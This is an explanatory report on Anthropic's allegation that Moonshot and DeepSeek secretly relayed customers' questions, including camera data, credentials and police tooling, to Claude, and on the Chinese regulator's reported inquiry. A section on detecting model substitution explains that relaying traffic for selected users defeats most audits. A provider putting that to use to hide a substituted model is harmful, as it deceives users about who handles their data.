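Anthropic describes five cases in which sensitive material reached Claude, two through Moonshot and three through DeepSeek. It offers them as examples and gives no total. They are probably not typical, because Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity for its report. Anthropic does not name the users or the companies they worked for, or say how Claude replied.

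### The Chengdu cameras

The only case with a link to the Chinese military came through Moonshot. According to Anthropic, a Kimi user uploaded surveillance data about one person from a closed-circuit television archive and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, in south-western China. Some of the cameras were outside facilities of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Others were outside a major state-owned enterprise and institutes affiliated with the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned group that makes radar and other defence electronics.

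Anthropic says the user was "likely" affiliated with the PLA but does not give its reasons. It says even less about the person on camera, who could have been a soldier, a suspected spy, a dissident or someone else.

### What "information about military facilities" means

ynet summed up the sensitive material as information related to military facilities. The phrase is accurate but easy to misread. It refers to pictures or records from cameras near such facilities, in the Chengdu case alone. Anthropic does not mention building plans, weapons data, internal documents or cameras inside a base, and none of the DeepSeek cases involves a Chinese military site.

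Some headlines made much stronger claims. The Polish iMagazine article *Kradli AI, by dogonić Zachód. Przypadkiem oddali Amerykanom państwowe i wojskowe tajemnice* (2026) was promoted with the claim that the Chinese and Russian militaries had given the United States their secrets. The headline of the Taiwanese 自由時報 article *習近平會氣瘋！偷用美國AI大翻車 解放軍敏感資料竟自動送上門* (2026) says that sensitive PLA data went to the Americans automatically, but the article refers more cautiously to a user with suspected links to the PLA.

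Footage from outside a base can still be useful to a foreign intelligence service. Camera systems often label each picture with a street name or building, so a list of cameras could help confirm which buildings the PLA uses, including offices in ordinary city blocks that satellite images may not identify. Several weeks of recordings could show when guards change shifts and when deliveries arrive, as well as faces and number plates. Someone who enters a defence institute at eight every morning probably works there, and a foreign service could try to identify and recruit that person. The camera angles would show which entrances the system covers and which it misses.

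What the user uploaded determines how much of this the Chengdu data could show. The archive concerned one person. If it contained only the moments when that person was in view, each gate might appear for a few seconds at a time, and the data would reveal far more about the person's life than about the base. Anthropic says the data "included video surveillance" but does not specify whether Claude received video clips, still images or a written list of sightings. A written list would contain no faces or number plates, but it could still give the cameras' locations and the times the person passed them.

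Intelligence services look for this kind of material. In another chapter of the same report, Anthropic describes suspected Russian spies who exploited flaws in camera-streaming services to access victims' live streams. A live stream is more useful than an old recording for following events, such as where a military convoy is today.

Anyone who read the question could also learn that a person probably connected to the PLA was tracking an individual across a whole city and had asked a commercial chatbot for help.

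### Code and passwords from Chinese companies

In the other Moonshot case, an engineer used Kimi to build an internal system for a major state-owned enterprise. According to Anthropic, the engineer's requests exposed internal code and live credentials (working passwords or access keys) belonging to several major Chinese companies, including well-known technology companies. The damage may therefore have reached well beyond the state-owned enterprise. Anthropic does not explain how one engineer came to have all the credentials, but the system may have needed a login for each of several suppliers' services.

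Working credentials can be more dangerous than the document or program that contains them, because anyone who has them can log in as a legitimate user. In its chapter on cybercrime, Anthropic describes attackers who started with one stolen developer token, a type of access key, and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. There is no evidence that anyone misused the credentials sent through Kimi.

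The companies could make those credentials useless by replacing them, but only if they knew about the leak. Anthropic does not say whether it warned them. Moonshot could probably find the engineer's session in its own records and identify the affected companies. The leaked code is harder to deal with because it may show how a system works and where its weaknesses are, and rewriting a large system can take months.

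### What DeepSeek's customers exposed

An employee of a Chinese technology company used what they thought was DeepSeek to analyse internal documents. Anthropic says these contained the full specifications, organisational structure and strategic aims of a flagship AI programme. If so, one AI developer's plans ended up on another's servers. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic used them commercially, but the company cannot make its strategy secret again.

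Engineers building a case-management system for a city's police also used DeepSeek. They made a tool that takes a citizen's national ID number and compares the person's movements with police records. People in China need this number to buy train tickets and check into hotels, so police can use it to link many separate records about one person.

The police case may have exposed less personal information than it seems. Anthropic describes the tool but does not say that real case files or ID numbers reached Claude, and engineers can build and test such a program with invented data. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) refers more loosely to "material from a Chinese police case-management system", which readers could take to mean police files. The code alone would still show which records the police combine and how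 they search them. Claude could also have received real records if the engineers kept some in their project folder, where a coding harness could have opened them.

The third DeepSeek customer was an IT operator working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the defence ministry. The operator's requests contained live credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic does not say what was in the database, so it is unclear whether it held military information. It is also unclear whether an outsider could have used the credentials, since some government databases accept logins only from computers on an internal network.

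### Other Chinese military and surveillance cases in the same report

Anthropic's report also has separate chapters on people who misused Claude for surveillance and weapons work. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic found people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran using Claude to make surveillance easier. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that Chinese military researchers used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences, with Taiwan as the target.

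Anthropic accuses those people of misusing its product. The five Kimi and DeepSeek customers believed they were using a Chinese model, so Anthropic does not accuse them of seeking out Claude. The air-defence software is therefore separate from the information Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly leaked, although both accounts come from the same document and involve the Chinese military.

### Users outside China

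Some people outside China use Chinese models through routing services, as many of Xiaomi's users did. If a programmer in Berlin selects a Kimi model on one of these services, the service might send the request to Moonshot, or to another company that runs Kimi's published weights on its own computers. If Moonshot received and relayed the request, the programmer's code would go from Germany to Moonshot, then through a reseller to Anthropic.

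Anthropic says DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed users' conversations into Claude, and that many of these conversations came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. It says the sensitive information came from individuals, major multinational companies and users connected to governments.

In discussing the individual companies, however, Anthropic mentions routing services only for Xiaomi. It does not say how many of the foreign users' conversations came from Moonshot or DeepSeek, and the number could be small. None of the five cases involves a company that Anthropic describes as multinational. Only the Russian case has a clear foreign connection, and Anthropic identifies the agency's country but not the operator's location.

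Anthropic's statement that it has no indication of "US persons'" data being exposed also concerns only Xiaomi, so it does not cover Americans who used Kimi or DeepSeek. In American law, the term generally includes citizens, permanent residents and American companies. Even for Xiaomi's users, the lack of any indication is weak evidence that no such data was exposed, because people rarely state their nationality when they ask a model to fix a program.

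At least some Chinese coverage paid less attention to foreign users. The headline of Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) mentions only Chinese users' data, although the article lists Xiaomi among the accused companies.

### How long Anthropic may have kept the data

Anthropic has not said whether it still has the material from these five cases. Its published rules give some idea of what it could have kept, but they differ by account type, and Anthropic does not say which types the resellers used.

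Anthropic normally deletes requests sent to Claude through its API, and the replies, within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Anthropic counted Moonshot's traffic from May to July and DeepSeek's in July. Under the normal rule, it would have deleted the last of those exchanges by the end of August, before it published its accusations on 10 September.

There are exceptions. If Anthropic's safety software flags a conversation for breaking its usage policy, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the software's risk scores for up to seven. It can also keep data longer when it needs to enforce its rules or comply with the law. Anthropic was investigating a large network of fraudulent accounts, so it had reason to keep at least some of the evidence. Flagged conversations from July 2026 could remain on its systems until July 2028.

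Different rules apply to consumer accounts, such as the flat-rate subscriptions that some resellers divide among their customers. If the account holder deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days, according to the company's *How long do you store my data?*. If the account holder allows Anthropic to use conversations to improve Claude, the company keeps them for five years, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

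When a conversation is relayed, the reseller controls these settings. The engineer who typed passwords into Kimi had no Claude account from which to delete anything. If the reseller used a consumer account and left the training option on, Anthropic could have used the engineer's code to train Claude. Nobody has shown that this happened, and it could not have happened under this setting if all the traffic went through API accounts.

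Anthropic's rules do not cover any copies that the resellers kept.

### Who at Anthropic could read it

Anthropic says its employees cannot, by default, read conversations from consumer accounts unless a user shares a conversation as feedback or the company needs to review it to enforce its usage policy. In a policy review, only designated members of its Trust & Safety team may see the conversation, and only when their work requires it. Anthropic has a separate page for business and API accounts.

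In February, Anthropic said it had traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers by examining metadata, information about a request such as when and where it was sent from. Metadata would have been less helpful for identifying a Kimi customer, because the request reached Anthropic from a reseller's account. Anthropic probably learned about the Chengdu cameras and the police tool from the requests themselves.

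Investigators could have used software to search millions of exchanges and then read only a few. Anthropic does not say how many people saw the material, or whether they read whole files or summaries.

Anthropic promises closer control over this access for its most powerful class of models, which includes Fable 5. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, introduced in June 2026, only a small group of approved reviewers can read retained conversations, and the system records each time they do so in a log they cannot alter. The policy does not cover Opus, which DeepSeek used and to which Moonshot allegedly sent most of its relayed requests.

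### Did the material go to the American government?

There is no public evidence that Anthropic gave any government the Chengdu data, the credentials or the company documents. In the introduction to its September report, which covers cases ranging from dating scams to cyberattacks, Anthropic says that in each case it "shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners, where appropriate". It does not name the authorities or describe what it shared about Moonshot and DeepSeek.

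Anthropic could share intelligence about a distillation campaign without sharing customers' files. It could give another AI company internet addresses, payment patterns and examples of suspicious prompts to help it find the same reseller. It could also tell officials that a PLA-linked user had uploaded camera data, without giving them the data. The sentence in the introduction does not make clear whether Anthropic did either.

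Anthropic says it gives government agencies information about customers and users only in response to legally valid requests, such as subpoenas or warrants, or in emergencies that threaten death or physical injury. Agencies can also ask it to preserve an account's data while they seek a legal order, Anthropic explains in a report on government requests. Such a request does not itself require Anthropic to hand anything over, but it could keep data from being deleted on the normal date.

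Anthropic says that it will usually tell users when a government asks for their data, and that it will ask agencies seeking a business customer's data to contact that customer first. These protections would be of little use to someone whose question Moonshot had relayed, because a notice sent to the reseller's account would not reach the engineer at the state-owned enterprise or the companies whose credentials were exposed.

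Anthropic's privacy policy also allows it to share personal data from consumer accounts with government authorities without waiting for a request. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces the version that took effect on 8 July 2026. It allows disclosure if Anthropic believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to deal with fraud or other illegal activity, prevent serious harm or enforce its terms. The resellers allegedly used false identities and stolen payment cards, so the fraud provision could apply to any consumer accounts they used, though this does not show that Anthropic disclosed anything.

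The possibility alone could worry Beijing. An American court can order Anthropic to hand over any of the Chengdu data it still has, so Chinese officials could make the same argument about Anthropic that it makes about Chinese companies.

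## How strong is the evidence, and what do the accused companies say?

The evidence that DeepSeek and Moonshot relayed their customers' questions to Claude comes from Anthropic. Anthropic can read the requests that reached Claude, and it knows when each one arrived, which accounts sent them, how those accounts paid and which network addresses they used. It cannot look inside the two companies' servers, read their contracts with suppliers or check what they told their customers, so it has observed some of what it claims and inferred the rest.

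### What Anthropic's own records can show

Anthropic's best-supported claim is that sensitive material reached Claude, because it could read the requests to check whether they contained the passwords and the Chengdu camera data.

It is harder to know whether customers saw Claude's replies, because Moonshot would have displayed them in its own app. The conversation history could help. If a Kimi user received Claude's answer and wrote back that it didn't work, the next request would contain Claude's answer and the complaint. If Kimi had answered the customer and Moonshot had only copied the question to Claude in the background, the history would contain Kimi's answer instead. Anthropic doesn't say that it checked this, but it seems to have had some way of telling the two situations apart, since it found no sign that Xiaomi used Claude's replies to serve customers.

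Anthropic's records could also support the claim that Moonshot saved exchanges. If a coded reference to Claude's reasoning from a customer's conversation reappears in a new session, someone must have kept it. Either Moonshot or the reseller could have done so, because both handled the reply.

Some of the allegations concern events that Anthropic could not have observed directly. For example, DeepSeek would have used its own servers to tag the users of coding harnesses, and Anthropic does not explain how it learned about the tags. DeepSeek may have left them in the requests it passed on, or its engineers may have asked Claude for help with the relaying software, in which case Anthropic could have read the code. Anthropic says SenseTime's staff used Claude to write their distillation software, so the second explanation is possible.

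Anthropic knows least about what the customers had agreed to. It admits that it does not know whether Moonshot notified them, and that admission is more reliable than two stronger claims in the same chapter. The introduction says that companies rerouted requests "without the knowledge or permission of those users", and the Moonshot case says the engineer at the state-owned enterprise "had no way of knowing".

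### How Anthropic identified the senders

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns to specific companies "with high confidence". In September it did not explain how it did this for Moonshot or DeepSeek. It had explained more in February, saying it compared network addresses, technical details of the requests and the systems that sent them. In some cases, other companies had seen the same senders on their own platforms. According to Anthropic, the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern, details of the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior employees, and the timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans.

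These are good methods, but Anthropic used them on a different kind of traffic. Prompts that Moonshot's staff write may contain traces of the staff, but a question from a Kimi customer mostly contains traces of the customer, so Anthropic needs separate evidence that Moonshot passed it on. The February findings show that Anthropic can investigate such accounts, but they don't show who relayed customers' questions in the summer.

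Outsiders cannot check the attribution, because Anthropic has published no logs. In another case from the September report, about a network of fake dating apps, Anthropic lists domain names, a network address and the apps' technical names, but it gives no such list for Moonshot or DeepSeek. Anthropic has reasons not to publish more, because the raw requests contain other people's secrets and a full account of its methods would help resellers avoid detection. It could still have let an independent auditor examine the records, but it does not mention doing so.

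Anthropic also gains if people believe its accusations. According to 林, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation lets competitors shorten their research and perhaps charge less. Anthropic has a political interest too, since it supports American limits on chip exports to China and argued in February that distillation strengthened the case for them. But the September report is embarrassing for Anthropic, because it shows that roughly 190 million requests got past its defences. Anthropic's interests make outside confirmation more valuable, though they don't make its account false.

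The American security agencies' announcement of 8 September provides only limited confirmation. Anthropic had been sharing technical details with authorities since at least February, so the agencies may have relied partly on its findings. The agencies also accused the companies of distillation, which is a different charge from passing on customers' questions.

### Could someone else have sent the questions?

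A third-party app may have mislabelled the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes how services that offer several companies' models through one connection may return answers from the wrong model because of a configuration mistake, cost-cutting or deception. Suppose a programmer in Shanghai selects DeepSeek on a transfer station that sells access to both DeepSeek and Claude, but a routing error sends the request to Claude. Anthropic would see a request from someone who clearly thought they were using DeepSeek, although DeepSeek never received it.

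Such an error could account for some of the five sensitive cases, and even for a large number of requests if the transfer station was busy. It would fit the DeepSeek allegation particularly well, because programmers who use coding harnesses often connect through such services. But it would not explain why DeepSeek tagged users or why Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning from saved conversations, if Anthropic is right about those details. A transfer station would also have little reason to make the switch on purpose, because Claude normally costs much more than DeepSeek, unless it was using stolen API keys that someone else paid for.

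A contractor could also have acted without Moonshot's knowledge. Moonshot was short of computing power in July and might have hired another company to run Kimi for some of its customers. That company could have saved money by using stolen keys to send the customers' questions to Claude instead. This would explain why real Kimi questions reached Claude and why customers believed Kimi had answered, but not why Moonshot trained on the replies, unless the contractor also sold them to Moonshot. Explaining the DeepSeek case the same way would require either a second contractor doing the same thing or one contractor working for both companies. Nobody has produced evidence of such a contractor.

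The reseller that delivered the questions to Anthropic is a less convincing culprit, because it could have obtained questions from Moonshot's servers only if Moonshot, or someone working for it, had sent them. The reseller could, however, have saved the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning to sell.

Anthropic says different senders sometimes shared the same resellers' accounts, so it may also have confused one company's requests with another's. If 5% of the 23 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot came from someone else, the count would be more than a million too high. Such a mix-up could also affect the claims about training, since several companies allegedly extracted Claude's reasoning and their requests may have looked alike. It matters less for the relaying claim when the text of a request shows that the user was talking to Kimi.

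Anthropic's account is simpler than these alternatives because a single decision by each company would explain the relaying, the saving and the training. The alternatives could still explain some of the traffic. A few mislabelled requests among the five examples would matter a great deal to the investigation, even if Anthropic were right about almost everything else.

### What Moonshot and DeepSeek have said

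Neither company appears to have publicly confirmed or denied that it relayed customers' questions to Claude. Their known responses to the wider dispute are brief:

- **February 2026:** DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's first accusation or to journalists' questions when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot denied that it had distilled Fable. The White House had just accused it of doing so, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.
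- **11 September 2026:** Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had declined to comment on the new accusations and that DeepSeek had not replied to a request sent outside business hours, according to 林.
- **12 September 2026:** Moonshot said on Kimi's official account that claims circulating online about its founder and employees were invented. It had reported the matter to the police and would take legal action against those responsible, according to 深圳商报's *月之暗面Kimi紧急声明* (2026).
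- **22 September 2026:** Neither company had commented publicly when news of the investigation broke, Stan wrote.

Moonshot did not mention Claude, customers' data or relaying in its statement of 12 September. The statement is easy to mistake for a reply to Anthropic because it came two days after Anthropic's report and the headline called it an urgent statement from Kimi.

Moonshot's July denial does not address the September accusation either. The denial was about Fable, so it could be true even if Moonshot relayed questions to Opus.

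The companies' silence doesn't amount to an admission, since a company that may face penalties has good reason not to discuss the facts in public, whether or not it did anything wrong. But it leaves open important questions that the companies could easily answer. Moonshot could say whether any outside model answered Kimi users between May and July, which supplier it used and where it told customers about the arrangement. DeepSeek could answer the same questions about programmers who used its models through a coding harness.

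### When Kimi calls itself Claude

Some people had already suspected a link between Kimi and Claude because Kimi sometimes introduced itself as Claude. China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026), a commentary from March, opens with an imagined office worker in Beijing who asks Kimi a question and gets the reply "Hi, I'm Claude". It points out that programmers can connect Claude's tools to Kimi, and says that Moonshot trained Kimi extensively on Claude's output, but it does not conclude that Claude wrote the reply.

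A language model cannot look up which company is running it, so the name it gives depends on its training data and the instructions that come with a request. Either could produce the wrong name. If the training data contains many conversations in which the assistant calls itself Claude, the model may do the same. A coding harness made for Claude may also include instructions that identify any connected model as Claude, and the model will usually use that name.

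Researchers call the problem identity confusion. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) uses the term for models that name the wrong developer or direct users to another company's documentation. In tests for *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. The four that named Anthropic came from the Allen Institute for AI, ByteDance, Mistral and Prime Intellect, none of which is among the seven companies Anthropic accused. Models also named DeepSeek four times, and some named more than one developer. In *STEMMA* (2026), most models that misidentified their developer named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

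A chatbot calling itself Claude is at most a reason to ask what its developer trained it on. It doesn't show that the user's question went to Anthropic. A chatbot calling itself Kimi is no more reliable as evidence, because a company that relays questions to Claude can instruct it to use that name.

### How outsiders could test which model answers

A tester can learn more by comparing many replies than by asking a model its name. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts several times to a suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model. Models generate text partly at random, so even the trusted copy's replies vary. The researchers therefore test whether replies from the two sources differ more from each other than replies from the same source do.

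To measure this, the test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character or word fragment. It finds the average count for pairs of replies from each source, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average for mixed pairs, which have one reply from each source. If all three averages are 40, the result is 40 + 40 − 2 × 40 = 0, and the tester has found no difference. If the mixed pairs average only 25, the result is 30.

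A result above zero could still be due to chance. To check, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times, repeating the calculation after each shuffle. If shuffled groups almost never give a result as high as 30, the two services are probably not running the same model in the same way.

Using an average of ten replies per prompt, Gao and colleagues detected every swap between different families of models, but they told closely related models apart, such as two versions of Meta's Llama, only about three-quarters of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 gave measurably different output from Meta's originals. The test does not show why the output differed. A provider may have swapped the model, compressed it to save money or added a hidden watermark.

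If Moonshot had answered every Kimi question with Claude, an outsider with a trustworthy copy of Kimi could probably have found out with a few hundred requests. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by their answers to questions at the edge of their knowledge, where each model tends to repeat its own mistakes. It caught all 155 substitutions in its main test by comparing resellers with the developers' official services. Kimi's official service is the one under suspicion, so the tester would have to compare it with Kimi's published weights, run on independent computers.

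The tester has to find replies that the genuine Kimi would have been unlikely to produce. A resemblance to Claude's replies would not be enough, because if Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's output, Kimi's replies will resemble Claude's even when Kimi answers by itself.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does this for services that replace only some of their replies. It runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all of a provider's replies somewhat more or less surprising, so the method corrects for this before counting the replies that still stand out.

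In the main experiments, the researchers sent 200 requests and replaced 10% of the replies with those of a similar model. Two older methods, one of them an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, never detected the substitution. *API-TAIL* detected it between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and settings. It detected at least 99% of substitutions when the replacement came from another developer, as Claude would in this case. That rate fell to between 54% and 96% when the researchers replaced only 5% of the replies.

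All these experiments replaced replies at random. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek selected particular users, which is much harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot company relays 1% of its traffic:

- **Random requests:** A tester who sends 200 requests can expect about two relayed replies and has an 87% chance of getting at least one. Two unusual replies may not be enough to prove anything, but the tester can collect more by sending more requests.
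- **Selected users:** The company picks one user in a hundred and relays everything that person asks. A tester with one account has a 99% chance of never receiving a relayed reply, whether they send 200 requests or 20,000. They would need 299 accounts to have a 95% chance that the company had picked at least one.

Even with 299 accounts, testers would find nothing if they typed their questions into the chat window while the company selected only people using coding harnesses. To test the DeepSeek allegation, they would have to use Claude Code or a similar program and give it realistic work.

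A new test could not show what happened in July, because DeepSeek may have stopped relaying since then. But some programmers may still have records on their computers of coding sessions from that month with what they thought was DeepSeek, and those might show it. If DeepSeek has published the weights of the version they selected, researchers could use a method like API-TAIL's to check whether that model was likely to have written the replies. They would need the complete requests, including the harness's standard instructions. Even a clear result would identify only the model, and investigators would need records from DeepSeek or its suppliers to find out who made the switch.

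## What did the regulator do in September 2026, and how do we know?

The CAC has the power to demand those records. According to other outlets' summaries of the story in The Information, the CAC summoned all seven companies that Anthropic had named, narrowed its attention to DeepSeek and Moonshot, and sent officials to their offices to question executives and staff. The article, by Qianer Liu and Jing Yang, cites unnamed people and is behind a paywall, so most of the details in circulation come from those summaries and a post by Yang on X.

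No other news organisation appears to have confirmed the investigation from its own sources by 24 September, and no Chinese authority appears to have announced it.

### Twelve days in September

The CAC's reported actions all took place in the twelve days between Anthropic's report and Liu and Yang's story. The summaries give the order of the actions but not the dates.

The CAC began by summoning all seven companies, according to a post by Yang that Stan quotes, and the probe "quickly zeroed in on DeepSeek and Moonshot". Accounts differ on who had to attend. 24 Канал's *Китай почав розслідування проти DeepSeek і Moonshot AI* (2026), a Ukrainian report, says the CAC called in the heads of the companies. 三村's *中国がDeepSeek・Kimiのを調査か* (2026), on a Japanese security news site, mentions only people connected with them. The difference matters because a compliance manager can give a regulator a quick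 explanation, but agreeing to change what a company does takes someone with the authority to commit it.

Officials then visited DeepSeek and Moonshot. They interviewed executives and employees to judge how serious the leak was, according to Sputnik's *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency. An executive might know who approved using an outside model, and an engineer might know which requests the company's software sent out. Their answers could also show whether a contractor had relayed questions without Moonshot's knowledge.

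The officials would not learn from interviews alone how many customers the leak affected or what those customers had typed. DeepSeek and Moonshot may still have that information in their server logs, but Sputnik mentions only interviews, so it is unclear whether the officials copied any records.

Sputnik also reports that the government worried DeepSeek and Moonshot might have exposed Chinese military, police and business information to the United States, and broken China's data-security rules, by sending data through an American company's AI system. 三村 found no published document establishing that state secrets had leaked or that either company had broken Chinese law. When the story appeared, the investigation was still open and the CAC had not decided on any penalty.

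### One story, many headlines

The number of headlines makes the investigation look better confirmed than it is. ynet opened its 23 September article by stating as fact that the Chinese authorities had begun an investigation. Sputnik credited "Western tech media". 24 Канал credited the American technology site Gizmodo, which had taken the story from The Information. *DeepSeek і Moonshot AI потрапили під розслідування в Китаї*, an article on the Ukrainian financial site Finance.ua, gave the story at fourth hand, using material from another Ukrainian outlet, НВ, and tracing the news through Gizmodo to The Information.

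Some details in the Ukrainian coverage differ from Anthropic's account. 24 Канал presents all 23 million of Moonshot's exchanges as user requests, which Anthropic does not. Both outlets also suggest that DeepSeek and Moonshot exposed the names and email addresses of hundreds of users. Anthropic's detailed cases give that figure only for Xiaomi.

Caixin, a Chinese business publication, covered Anthropic's accusations on 12 September. That was ten days before the news of the investigation, so its article cannot confirm that the investigation took place.

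A story with one origin can still be right. Liu and Yang put their names to this one and cite more than one person, and the details they report give some idea of who those people might be. A Moonshot employee would know that officials had come to the company's office, but might well not know that the CAC had summoned six other companies. Someone who knew about all seven is more likely to work for the regulator or to have spoken to people at several of the companies. The officials' purpose is hard to know from the outside, though an employee could have guessed it from their questions. "People with knowledge of the matter" could describe any of these people, so readers can't tell which details came from someone who was in the room.

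DeepSeek and Moonshot's silence is weak evidence that the story is true, because both companies depend on the CAC's approval and have reason to keep quiet either way.

### What the Chinese government has said

三村 had found no CAC announcement of the investigation by 24 September. Two other official statements are easy to mistake for a response because they appear in coverage of the investigation.

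Sputnik's article on the investigation ends with remarks that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, made to reporters on 9 September. She said China's progress in AI came from its own technological efforts and from openness to cooperation, and she asked the United States not to make false accusations. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American agencies' distillation charge the same day. Both statements came a day before Anthropic published its allegations about customers' data, so neither can be a comment on the investigation that Anthropic's report set off.

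The CAC publicises some of its enforcement work. In July 2025 it announced that it had summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. On 30 April 2026 it announced an investigation of AI applications over data security and harmful content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security*. The CAC published the first-phase results on 6 July. The companies involved included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Huawei and Xiyu (MiniMax's Chinese name).

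There is official evidence that the CAC investigated DeepSeek over data security in 2026, but it concerns an earlier and broader campaign. The CAC announced the results of that campaign two months before Anthropic made its allegations about relaying.

The CAC's silence in September is only slight evidence against The Information's story. The agency took more than two months to produce results in the spring campaign, and in September it had been working on this investigation for less than two weeks. But it announced the spring campaign at the start, so it could have announced this investigation too if it had wanted the public to know.

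### What a summons is

The Chinese word for this kind of summons is *yuetan*, roughly "an arranged talk". The Data Security Law lets a regulator hold one with an organisation whose data handling carries a relatively large security risk, and tell the organisation to fix the problem. PIPL has a similar provision for personal information, which lets the regulator call in a company's legal representative or the person mainly in charge. The regulator doesn't first have to establish that the company broke the law, and, as Stan notes, a summons isn't a court proceeding.

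Opening a formal case, called *li'an*, is a separate step. Under the CAC's rules on administrative enforcement procedure, in force since June 2023, officials should open a case when they suspect a violation that calls for a penalty and the matter falls within their authority. A head of the office must approve the case and assign at least two officers to it.

Once an agency opens a formal case, China's Administrative Penalty Law gives it 90 days to reach a decision, unless other rules set a different limit. Before imposing a penalty, the agency has to tell the company what it proposes to do and why, and listen to the company's answer. A summons does not start the 90 days. The CAC can summon a company, hear its explanation, ask for changes and take no further action.

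The reported office visits went further than a talk, but they don't prove that the CAC opened a formal case. PIPL allows regulators to question people, inspect premises, and copy contracts and records when supervising personal information, even without a formal case. Officials could have visited Moonshot's office to find out whether to open one.

The reporting indicates that seven companies were summoned and two of them are under active inquiry, but it does not show that the CAC has opened a formal case against either. The words "probe" and "investigation" can describe an informal inquiry or a formal case. Sputnik uses *yuetan* for the interviews at the two offices and *diaocha*, the general Chinese word for an investigation, for the whole affair. It does not use *li'an*, the term for opening a formal case.

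### Why DeepSeek and Moonshot, and why not Xiaomi?

Yang attributes the choice to Anthropic's examples of Chinese military, police and company data, all of which involve DeepSeek or Moonshot. The CAC has given no public reason.

If Yang is right, Anthropic's choice of examples influenced which companies the CAC investigated. If Anthropic had described a Chinese ministry's documents among Xiaomi's replayed sessions, the CAC might have visited Xiaomi too. The other developers' traffic could contain equally sensitive material that Anthropic did not notice or chose not to publish.

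Xiaomi's absence from the investigation is still puzzling. It too allegedly fed users' conversations to Claude, and it is the only one of the three companies for which Anthropic gives even a rough number of people affected. A regulator concerned mainly with personal information would have had an obvious reason to investigate all three.

The origin of Xiaomi's data may explain some of this. Many of the affected users came through routing services popular abroad, so there may have been less Chinese data for the CAC to worry about. Xiaomi's alleged campaign was also much smaller and happened earlier in the year. But nobody has reported that the CAC considered any of this.

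No one has reported that the CAC cleared Xiaomi, one of the seven companies it reportedly summoned. The seven also include Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and SenseTime, which Anthropic does not accuse of feeding their own customers' conversations to Claude. The CAC may have summoned them to find out whether they had also done this.

### Did other AI companies start their own audits?

The French technology site Clubic covered the investigation in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026). In a line promoting the article, Clubic said that other AI companies were launching their own audits, without naming the companies or giving a source.

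No good source supports the claim. Sputnik, 24 Канал and Finance.ua do not mention audits, and no company appears to have announced one. Clubic may have taken the claim from the paywalled part of The Information's article. If so, it would rest on the same unnamed people as the rest of the story.

Such audits would make sense, because a company that had just been summoned would want to know whether its own engineers, or a supplier, had been sending customers' text to a foreign model. It could search its servers' outgoing traffic for connections to resellers and check its accounts for payments to them. It could do this privately, so the lack of announcements does not rule out such audits.

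## Which Chinese rules govern sending users' personal information abroad?

Before a chatbot company sends its users' personal information abroad, Chinese law requires it to have a legal basis, tell users who will receive the information, and assess the risks. The company also generally needs users' consent to that particular transfer. Depending on how many people are involved and how sensitive the information is, it may also need a CAC review, a CAC standard contract or a certificate. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek has said publicly whether it took any of these steps before allegedly relaying questions to Claude.

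Most of these duties come from the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), or PIPL, which covers information about any identified or identifiable person. A programmer's question about why a function crashes on an empty list is not personal information if nothing in the request points to a person. It becomes personal information if the programmer's name or a list of customers is sent with it.

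PIPL therefore has little to do with some of the most embarrassing material in Anthropic's account. The technology company's AI plans and the state-owned enterprise's code are business secrets, which other Chinese rules may protect. The Chengdu camera data, however, concerns a person, and so would the police material if it included real records.

### Legal basis, notice and consent

A company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal information, from collecting it to deleting it. One basis is consent, and another is that the company needs the information to perform a contract with the person. When someone asks Kimi to shorten a CV, Moonshot has to process the CV to do so, and it can probably rely on the contract.

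The conditions are stricter when a company gives the information to another organisation that will decide how to use it. The company must tell people the recipient's name and contact details, what kinds of information it will get and what it will do with them. The company must then obtain their "separate consent". If the recipient is abroad, the company must also explain how people can exercise their rights against the recipient, for example by asking for a copy of their data.

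Before relaying a user's question, Moonshot would have had to tell the user that Anthropic, an American company, would receive it, and why. Moonshot would also have had to name the reseller if the reseller made its own decisions about the data. The user could then have agreed or refused.

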